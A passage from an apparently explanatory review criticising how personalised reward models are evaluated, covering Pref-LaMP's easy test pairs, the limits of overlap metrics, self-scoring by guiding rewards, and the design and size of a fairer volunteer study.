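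However, Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste. The rejected title in each pair belongs to another paper on a similar topic, so a reward model can often choose correctly by matching the title to the abstract. This would explain why a single reward does so well. Word overlap is also an imperfect measure of what an author would like, since a good title can use different words. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao compared ROUGE-L with BLEU, another overlap measure, the same candidate out of 64 scored highest on both only 12 to 37% of the time.

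Using a reward model to evaluate the output it guided is worse, because a language model guided by a reward will produce text that the reward scores highly, whether or not anybody likes it. The single reward on Pref-LaMP scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although their overlap with the authors' titles was only half a point higher. GenARM, a shared reward model designed for steering, scored its own titles higher 99.8% of the time, even though they overlapped slightly less with the authors' titles than the unguided ones did.

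Better test pairs might make accuracy more informative. Ma, Gao and colleagues ranked six ordinary reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the answers each model led to. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for further training, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 for a benchmark built from PRISM. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of reward models' performance in practice, but with six models a correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Their automated judge also scored the answers against the same personal criteria they used to build the test pairs, which favours their benchmark.

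### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the value of a personalised reward model, researchers need to compare it with a shared one that uses the same embedding, training comparisons and amount of tuning. Otherwise, gains from a better language model can be mistaken for gains from personalisation, as results with the newer Skywork embeddings show. The test users should not appear in the training data, and every method should be given the same number of their past choices.

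The people whose preferences the model has learned should judge the quality of the responses. For each new prompt, a volunteer could compare the answers scored highest by the shared reward, by their own reward and by another volunteer's reward. All the answers would come from the same pool of candidates, and the volunteer wouldn't know which reward had selected which. If people like the answers selected with another volunteer's reward as much as those selected with their own, the benefit doesn't come from matching individual preferences. The comparison should also include a simple alternative, such as putting the volunteer's past choices in the prompt. Asking some questions twice would show how consistent people's choices are, which limits how accurately any model could predict them.

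Such a study would have to be much larger than PReF's. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from 50%, it would need about 2,200 independent choices, or 145 volunteers making 15 each. If the benefit varies between people as much as it seems to have in PReF's study, it would need about 600 volunteers.
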